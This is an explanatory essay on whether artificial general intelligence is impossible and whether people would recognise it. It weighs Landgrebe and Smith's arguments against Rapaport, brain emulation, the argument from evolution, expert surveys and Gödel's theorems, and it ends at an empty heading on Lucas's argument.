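# Is artificial general intelligence impossible to build, and would we recognise it if it were built?

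## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, learning and conversing. Several large companies are trying to build one, but some philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists hold that such a machine is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have defended this view in two editions of a book and in a recent essay. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call AGI "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. In a University at Buffalo press release for the first edition, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the obstacles would require a revolution in mathematics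 greater than the invention of calculus.

A separate claim is that a real machine intelligence would be so unlike ours that nobody would recognise it as intelligence. People more often make this claim about extraterrestrials. The Conversation's essay on thinking machines, *What does it mean to think*, raises the possibility that alien minds could be so different from ours that we could pass close by each other without either side noticing. The same reasoning applies to a computer, which shares neither our bodies nor our evolutionary history.

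Both claims rest on words that people understand in several ways, and an argument that works on one understanding may do nothing on another.

### Definitions of AGI

Whether AGI counts as impossible, decades away or already on sale depends a good deal on the definition. The publisher's description of the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) uses an ordinary one, an AI that could equal or exceed human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith's requirements for such a system are more demanding. In a reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, reads them as asking for a near-perfect emulation of human intelligence at work in the real world. He quotes their statement that for a machine meant to replace people in complex tasks "inexact predictions are insufficient", and objects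 that people do not make exact predictions either.

Rapaport's own definition is looser. He defines AGI as a single system that does, in a coordinated way, most or all of what separate AI programs now do, and it only has to fall somewhere within the range of human intelligence. He distinguishes two ways of copying a person's behaviour. A machine *simulates* the behaviour if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and *emulates* it if it also goes through the same internal steps, perhaps down to the same data structures. His AGI only has to simulate. An argument that nobody can copy the workings of a brain would therefore not rule it out, unless copying the brain were the only way to produce the same abilities.

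The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, needed a definition of AGI that people could check. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available and can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. No human would meet this definition, since nobody is an excellent lawyer, actuary, translator and chemist at once, and no AI system meets it yet.

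By other definitions, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. Musser contrasts him with Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than a person needs. A machine could match people at every task and still fail Bach's test. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has also declared AGI achieved. According to R&D World (2026), he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

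Some of this disagreement comes from conflating how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while the early language models, in Agüera y Arcas's view, were general but not very good. Someone who requires only breadth will say AGI arrived a few years ago, while someone who also requires expert performance at every kind of task will say it doesn't exist yet.

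The ordinary definition of AGI concerns what a system can do, not whether it understands or is conscious. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who ask about AGI now want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. Searle grants that the answers are good and questions whether producing them amounts to understanding. A proof that no computer can understand or feel anything would not by itself show that AGI is impossible, though it might show that AGI would lack something more important than capability.

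### Algorithms and Turing machines

Most arguments for impossibility concern what computers can do, whatever their speed or design, so they need a general account of what a computer is. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone could follow without understanding their purpose, like the school method for long division. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine for carrying out algorithms. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. A finite table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next, based on the symbol being read and the machine's current state. The Point, a magazine of essays, describes this machine as able to carry out any calculation that a person could do with pen and paper.

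Turing also showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of all the others. Its operator writes another machine's table on the tape as data, and the universal machine looks up and executes those instructions. A laptop is a universal machine with a limited tape, and so is the hardware that runs a chatbot. The chatbot's neural network consists of a very long series of multiplications, additions and similar steps. The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. It is a thesis and not a theorem because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but few people dispute it. It leaves open whether people are following a mechanical procedure in everything they do with their minds.

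### Four meanings of "impossible"

The strictest kind of impossibility is logical or mathematical, and Turing's halting problem is the standard example. No program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program P, uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "loops". H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist. A proof of this kind is final, but it counts against AGI only if people can do what it shows machines cannot, because AGI only has to match people.

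Physical law rules out other things, such as a perpetual motion machine, which contradicts no theorem of mathematics but would break the laws of thermodynamics. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to such a machine. Rapaport responds by citing two AGI researchers, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who reject the same comparison, arguing that no known law of physics rules out AGI. Anything that logic, mathematics or physical law rules out is impossible *in principle*, since no amount of money, time or cleverness would make it possible.

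A weaker claim, impossibility *in practice*, is that AGI is physically possible but people could never have the knowledge, money or precision to build it. Landgrebe and Smith describe their thesis as mathematical, yet much of it seems to belong here. In their latest essay they say they do not consider the behaviour of a complex system such as the brain uncomputable once its dynamics are known, but they deny that anyone can obtain the equations and starting conditions. Rapaport had already pressed them on this point. He distinguishes a "Logical Cannot" (there cannot be any mathematical methods for modelling complex systems) from an "Epistemic Cannot" (no methods now known will do it), and accuses them of asserting the first on evidence for the second. That evidence would not establish even impossibility in practice, because the lack of a method now does not show that people could never find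 one.

Finally, some critics think the idea of AGI is confused, like the idea of a largest number. The Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, in remarks to the New York Times reprinted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, denies that there could be an "omniscient, omnipotent solver of every problem". He is surely right, but people can't solve every problem either, and the ordinary definition requires only that a system match people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a mathematical preprint, argues more carefully that a system can be general only relative to a stated distribution of tasks and a stated budget of resources, so a claim of general intelligence that leaves out the distribution has no definite content. A definition can meet this objection by specifying both, as the Forecasting Research Institute's roughly does by naming occupations,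 a share of tasks and a cost.

These claims differ from the claim that AGI will not come soon, or will not come from current methods. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, told the same newspaper that "the technology we're building today is not sufficient to get there", which is a forecast about one family of techniques. The article added that the missing idea could arrive tomorrow, though the industry would then need years to develop it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, disputes that AGI is close and proposes systems built from several different parts. A person can agree with both Frosst and Marcus and still expect AGI within the lifetime of people now living.

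### Three readings of "unrecognisable"

The claim that we wouldn't recognise AGI also has stronger and weaker readings. The strongest is that no test could ever reveal it. *The Relativity of AGI* offers something close to this, a proof that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. The proof doesn't assume that the machine's thinking is strange to us, so it applies equally to a machine that thinks exactly as we do. It also doesn't rule out good judgements in particular cases. As Rapaport points out about the halting problem, programmers often know that a given program will stop.

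A milder reading is that we would tend not to notice. This is a claim about human habits, which better tests or more patience could overcome. It has some historical support. Musser writes that for decades the field responded to each advance, from chess programs to chatbots, by redrawing the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart.

The remaining reading is about language. Daily Philosophy's *Can Machines Think?* asks whether thinking done in an alien, machine-like way would count as thinking. Everyone might know exactly what the machine can do and still decline to call it intelligent, much as people disagree over whether a submarine swims, and experiments could hardly settle the question.

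All the readings assume that machine intelligence would be strange. The usual reason is that learning systems solve problems by finding patterns within patterns in masses of data, which no person would do. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists and philosophers write for the public, sets out that reasoning but casts doubt on the conclusion.

The claim that AGI is impossible and the claim that we would not recognise it are independent. AGI might be possible and either easy or hard to recognise. It might also be impossible even though we would know it if we saw it, as we would know a perpetual motion machine. Anyone who holds both claims has to explain what would go unrecognised if nobody can build a machine with general intelligence. It can hardly be AGI in the ordinary sense, because people would see a machine matching them at most cognitive tasks, whatever they chose to call it. It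 would have to be some other intelligence, perhaps one that excels at things people never attempt, and anyone who holds both claims would need to describe it and explain why it counts as intelligence.

Combining the two claims also weakens the argument, often made by sceptics, that no machine has yet shown general intelligence. If we would fail to notice machine intelligence, then not having noticed any is weak evidence against it. And someone who reserves the word "intelligence" for minds like ours may be making a single claim twice, since that definition already excludes a machine unlike us.

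### Surveys of expert opinion

Journalists and campaigners often cite surveys of AI researchers in this dispute. Most of the surveys asked about something other than impossibility.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, published a panel report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), along with a survey. The survey asked whether "scaling up" current approaches could lead to AGI, and 76% of respondents called this unlikely or very unlikely, according to Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. Of the 475 people surveyed, 67% were academics and 53% were from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The result concerns only methods that existed by early 2025, so it has no bearing on whether AGI is impossible.

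AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. It asked when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account in Portfolio, gives the middle answer as 2042, down from 2061 in the 2016 round. When asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, respondents gave a date of 2098. The two questions describe almost the same situation, but their answers differ by 56 years, nearly three times the change in the first answer since 2016. Only about 10% of those invited replied, of whom 1,580 were included in the analysis, and the survey team thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the leading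 companies. The 2042 date is indirect evidence that most respondents don't think such machines are impossible, but it doesn't show how many expect them never to be built.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%, as did the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction. If this happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065; the superforecasters' median is 2047. This comes closer to the impossibility claim, since someone who gives 80% can give impossibility at most 20%. Even that 20% has to cover AGI arriving after 2100, AGI never arriving, and, because the question is about recognition as well as construction, a machine that meets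 the definition while the panel still disagrees about it.

In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers online about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, four respondents (3.9%) answered that nobody can achieve AGI, and 22.3% said that it already exists. 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so doubt about current methods was more than ten times as common as belief in impossibility. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be very reliable.

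Four polls from 2012 and 2013 asked experts by what year they would be 90% confident that human-level AI had arrived. The polls allowed the answer "never", and 16.5% of the experts gave it. This answer is ambiguous, because someone who thinks AGI is impossible would choose it, but so would someone who puts the chance of AGI at 85% and does not expect that estimate to rise.

Expert opinion is a weak guide here. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared the forecasts of five kinds of expert and found none especially reliable, although every group had moved its forecasts earlier in recent years. Rapaport makes a related objection to Landgrebe and Smith, who argue against AGI by citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the mathematics it would need. He replies that the verdict of two great physicists does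 not show that nobody will ever find that mathematics.

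## Does the human brain show that general intelligence can be built?

The commonest reply to the claim that general intelligence is impossible points to the human brain, which seems to be an example of it. The reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The human brain is generally intelligent.
3. Therefore, the laws of physics allow a physical system to be generally intelligent.

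The argument from the human brain is an existence proof, meaning that it shows something is possible by giving an example. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in the 1970s. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a passage in which he compares AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible before people managed it.

The conclusion is about physics. It leaves open whether a computer could be generally intelligent and whether people could ever build one. Getting that far takes two more premises:

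4. A computer can reproduce whatever makes the brain intelligent. (If so, AGI is possible in principle.)
5. People can obtain the knowledge and resources to make such a computer. (If so, AGI is possible in practice.)

Few people in this debate deny that brains are physical, though a dualist might hold that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers grants that human-level AI may be impossible if such a mind exists and nobody can copy or create its effects, but he sees little evidence for one. Landgrebe and Smith call their position a version of strict materialism, so they have to dispute one of the two added premises rather than the existence proof itself.

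The premise that brains are generally intelligent is true almost by definition if AGI only has to match people. It is false under the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition, which no single person meets. A defender of the existence proof could answer that a large enough computer might run many human-level systems, each trained differently, that together meet the stricter definition.

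### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

The Church-Turing thesis doesn't show that a computer can do what a brain does, because it covers only mechanical procedures, and people may not be following one when they think. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger conjecture, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch thought this principle was the physical assumption underlying the Church-Turing thesis. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues that he was mistaken. If so, someone can accept the thesis and still doubt the principle.

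*Simulation Quantization* (2014) explains that a "perfect" simulation, in Deutsch's sense, must match a system's inputs and outputs, with the same probabilities, but not its internal steps. This is close to what Rapaport means by "simulation". Although a simulated storm gets nobody wet, a computer that simulates a person doing a sum produces a real answer, and AGI is a matter of answers and actions.

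Deutsch showed that a Turing machine cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he wanted, and he described a universal quantum computer that can. This makes little difference to what is possible in principle. *Quantum gravity computers* points out that an ordinary computer can simulate any finite-dimensional quantum system to any desired accuracy, though the time required generally grows exponentially. Writing out the full state of *n* two-state particles takes 2ⁿ numbers, which is about a thousand for ten particles and about 10⁹⁰ for 300. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) therefore treats the Turing machine as good enough for studying what is computable, if computation time is ignored.

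Landgrebe and Smith lay out the argument from this principle to AGI in three steps before attacking it:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ). Here *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system, including the interactions among its parts, *t* is time and ħ is a constant of nature. Applying U(t) to the starting state gives the state at time *t*.
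3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone wants.

If the argument is sound, nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

AGI might still be possible even if no algorithm could reproduce the brain's processes. Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes of this kind. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. Such a device would be a machine, though not a computer in Turing's sense.

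### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

Landgrebe and Smith first object that the principle is an unproved conjecture. They add that modern physics offers only very incomplete models of nature, which, with small exceptions, suit artificial or highly idealised settings. They are right that the principle is unproved. *Quantum gravity computers* supports it by citing the routine simulation of cars in wind tunnels and of bridges before construction, which is encouraging but falls far short of covering every physical process. However, the argument for AGI only requires that computers can simulate brains, which are warm tissue at ordinary pressures, far from the black holes and particle collisions where physicists most expect their theories to break down. To turn this objection into an argument that AGI is impossible, someone would have to identify a process in the brain that no computer can simulate.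 Landgrebe and Smith do not try to, since they accept that the behaviour of a complex system may be computable once its dynamics are known.

Their second objection is that we can't obtain those dynamics. To use the equation above for a human brain, we would have to specify *H* and the starting quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. I doubt that any defender of AGI thinks this is feasible.

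The usual reply is that a useful model can leave out the particles. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so there are around 10¹⁵ particles for each one. The simplest model neurons reduce this to a unit that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold, while more detailed ones track the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), calls it a strictly empirical question whether a faithful model needs only neurons and their connections or must go down to individual molecules. Hormones, the non-neuronal cells known as glia, and the diffusion of signalling chemicals might also matter.

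There is reason to think the exact state of every particle is irrelevant. People stay intelligent through a fever or a cup of coffee, though either disturbs a huge number of molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50% of the synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, can differ between two roundworms of the same age and sex. Both worms still crawl and feed, so those abilities can't depend on one exact pattern of connections. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, since intoxicating drugs and brain diseases impair thinking. But a drug alters vast numbers of molecules in a systematic way. Its effects show that a model needs the right chemistry, which is a much smaller demand than the right starting position for 10²⁶ particles.

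A machine can also match a person's abilities without copying any person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This is a serious fault in a copy of the writer but matters much less for AGI. An AGI has to remember and reason as well as people do, but it doesn't need anyone's childhood memories, so its builders largely avoid the need to measure a brain's starting state.

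Landgrebe and Smith finally object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it would not be a predictive model of an open environment. In a non-ergodic system, the long-run average along one history can differ from the average over all possible histories. This objection seems to me the weakest of the three. A brain isn't a predictive model of its environment in their sense either, yet they say it responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". A simulation in Deutsch's sense has to match the brain's outputs for any inputs, so it would react to events rather than replay one history. Connected to cameras and a keyboard, it would face the same unpredictable world as the original brain and cope about as well.

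The remaining claim is that people will never obtain an adequate model of intelligence at any level of detail, by any method. This claim is about what people can do in practice, and the attempts to model real brains are some evidence about it.

### How far brain emulation has got

Chalmers argues that AGI can be built by this route. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries.

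1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long).
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long).

A "defeater" is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block would object that an emulation might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. The premise most in doubt is therefore the capacity to emulate a brain.

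To emulate a brain, researchers must record its activity while it is alive, map its wiring after death, and build a working model from the recordings and the map. To map the wiring, they slice the preserved brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, image each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice while people correct the software's mistakes. The finished map is called a *connectome*. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues' report and the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

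| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete maps | A few basic behaviours, for seconds at a time |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole-brain images, with tracing under way | Mostly single circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | One male nervous system and one female brain | Whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming circuits |
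| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Detailed models of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

The fly connectome is the largest complete map of an adult brain so far, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The human sample in the table is 0.00007% of the brain.

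Computers can already run much bigger brain models than anyone has accurate data for. In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. According to the technology news site GeekWire, it had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. One second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute, which is fast for a model this detailed. The team built it from databases of mouse cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any individual mouse. It has no plasticity, the process by which brains rewire themselves, so it cannot learn that way. It also leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond, and represents the senses only crudely. Anton Arkhipov, a team member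 from the Allen Institute who also co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, warned that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

The human cortex has 21 billion neurons, about 2,300 times as many as the Fugaku model. According to the project's website, running a model at the scale of the human brain would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second, some 23 times Fugaku's speed, and one to three million gigabytes of memory. These figures are for much simpler neurons than those in the Fugaku simulation, but they are not absurdly large.

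*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the project's short summary, calls a shortage of data the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No one has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal, even the worm. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of the zebrafish larva's brain, and they are usually too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect severe physical constraints to keep researchers from recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. These constraints don't apply to mapping the wiring, because researchers can keep dead tissue under a microscope for as long as the work takes. A human emulation would therefore depend on inferring how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, and nobody yet knows how to do this. This supports Landgrebe and Smith's doubts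 about obtaining the parameters, even at the level of neurons.

Money is another obstacle, though a shrinking one. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at $16,500 for the original worm connectome and around $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that a mouse connectome would cost $200 to 300 million for imaging and $7 to 21 billion for people to check the tracing. Better software would reduce the cost of checking, and according to the project's summary, the total price should approach $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost about as much as a large national infrastructure programme.

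The project team thinks emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute says a human emulation will eventually be built, but probably not for a few decades. Both forecasts come from people who work on brain models and would like more funding for them, and earlier projects have disappointed. An essay on the State of Brain Emulation Report's website cites the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals, with about €1 billion over ten years. The work produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder than expected.

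None of this comes close to general intelligence, and it may never. But researchers have found nothing that would make human emulation impossible in principle.

### The argument from evolution

Emulation is only one way to build AGI, and Chalmers offers another argument that doesn't depend on it:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI (before long).
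3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long).

The argument for the second premise is that evolution works by variation and selection, without intelligence or foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to get the same result much faster. Chalmers lists possible objections, for example that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

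The appeal to luck is stronger than it looks. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who both write on the long-term future of AI, compare two hypotheses. On *Non-hard Intelligence*, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. On *Hard Intelligence*, reaching human-level intelligence takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. On either hypothesis, any beings able to consider the question would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, so our existence is weaker evidence for Non-hard Intelligence than it seems. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the process that produced the observers also guaranteed what they would observe.

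How much evidence remains depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

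Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers to which you belong. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, the chance was 1%. The probability of heads is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning the number exactly cancels that advantage, so the probability of heads is one half.

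The two assumptions give very different results when applied to evolution. If we treat ourselves as random members of the class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence gives no reason to prefer Non-hard Intelligence, because everyone in that class sees that intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. The Self-Indication Assumption makes Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it implies that many more planets have observers like us. That would nearly settle the matter, but the assumption has other consequences that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who thinks there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist would have to become certain that they do.

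Someone who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom find it in animals outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive intelligence separately from us. Our existence didn't require any of these animals to become intelligent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, likewise counts them as unbiased evidence. This evidence is limited because the ancestor we share with them already had neurons, which may themselves have been very unlikely to evolve, and because no other living species has reached human-level intelligence.

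The timing of our evolution also suggests how many improbable steps it took. Suppose that intelligent life requires *n* "hard steps" in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all *n* within a time *t* is then proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of roughly 5.5 billion, so we arrived after about 80% of the available time. Among planets where intelligent life evolves, the share where it evolves this early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven and about one in five billion for a hundred. So our evolution probably involved no more than a handful of hard steps, and certainly not hundreds. On the same model, at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But even one hard step could be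 arbitrarily improbable, so having few of them does not mean that intelligence evolves easily.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument, although it does weaken it somewhat under the less generous assumption. They are more pessimistic about rerunning evolution on a computer. They estimate that simulating the neural activity of a billion years of animal life within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. A well-designed search could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection for resistance to parasites, but they could not tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

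The selection effect does not undermine the existence proof. Even if human-level intelligence evolves on only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it is physically possible, because it evolved here. The effect does weaken the further inference that intelligence must be easy to produce. But even if it is hard to produce, engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can study working brains.

### Can people build what they do not understand?

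Another argument for impossibility is that people would have to understand how minds work to build one. No mind can fully understand itself, the argument goes, so people can't build a machine as intelligent as they are. Landgrebe and Smith defend a related argument. They do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models a complex system as a whole, whether people write the model themselves or use optimisation algorithms to produce it.

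A group of people might be able to build a general intelligence even if, as may well be true, no one can hold a complete description of their own brain in their head. Thousands of people who each know part of an airliner's design can build the airliner together, though no one person knows every part. The group also wouldn't need a complete description of the brain if intelligence has general principles that are shorter than a list of every connection, as the principles of flight are shorter than a description of a bird.

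The claim that builders must understand what they build has more direct counterexamples. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding. Chalmers observes that the standard way to create human-level intelligence today is biological reproduction, which parents can do without knowing any neuroscience. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that parents start with living cells that already carry out most of the process, and that evolution had billions of years.

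The roundworm gives the argument some support. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of its 300 or so neurons since 1986, but forty years later no one has completely emulated a worm. One reason is that the diagram doesn't specify how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds. Copying a brain without understanding its parts has therefore failed so far, even for one of the simplest nervous systems. But the missing knowledge is about cells and synapses, whereas the argument claims that people can never understand a whole mind.

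Trained neural networks are a better test, because people build them deliberately. Engineers write a learning procedure that repeatedly compares the network's output with examples and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. They choose the procedure and the data but not the resulting numbers, and they mostly can't explain what those numbers do. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models built this way are partial models of a complex system and produce mostly correct syntax. No engineer wrote the rules of syntax into the network. So people can build at least some abilities without understanding how the finished system produces them.

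Landgrebe and Smith answer that this success won't extend to human intelligence as a whole. A theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, but they correctly point out that it doesn't show that training on a finite amount of data will find the right settings. The argument then depends on whether any learning procedure could find a mind like ours with the data and computing power available. It no longer depends on whether the builders understand the mind, since they lacked that understanding for syntax too.

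## Do Gödel's theorems show that minds can do what no machine can?

The argument that AGI is possible because human brains exist assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever makes the brain intelligent. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that this assumption is false, because people can recognise mathematical truths that no computer could prove. They rely on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Logicians accept the theorems, but most reject Lucas and Penrose's argument.

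### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A *formal system* has an exact language, a set of starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements, all explicit enough for a computer to check every step. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe adding and multiplying whole numbers. A proof is a list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a rule. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

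Gödel's first theorem shows that any consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. So arithmetic, unlike Euclidean geometry, has no complete set of axioms, meaning one that proves or disproves every statement in its language.

To show this, Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". Arithmetic is about numbers, so he first needed a way to express claims about proofs as claims about numbers. He gave every symbol a code number, which gave every statement and every proof a code number too, much as a computer stores a document as a long string of digits. The claim that a list of statements proves a particular statement then becomes a claim about how two numbers are related, which anyone can check by calculation.

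The statement also has to refer to itself. An English sentence adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine shows how this can happen without the word "this":

"Has no proof when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof when preceded by its own quotation.

If you take the phrase in quotation marks and put its quotation in front of it, you get the whole sentence back, so the sentence means that it has no proof itself. Gödel did something similar with numbers when he filled a gap in a formula with that formula's own code number.

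Call the system F and the resulting statement G. Suppose F proved G. Some number would then be the code of that proof, and F could confirm this by calculation. F would therefore prove that G has a proof, which is the opposite of G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. Since that is exactly what G states, G is true. (F cannot prove the opposite of G either, on a slightly stronger assumption than consistency.)

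This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside Peano Arithmetic. The logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) that Peano Arithmetic itself proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F contains Peano Arithmetic and could prove its own consistency, it could therefore also prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

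### Lucas's argument

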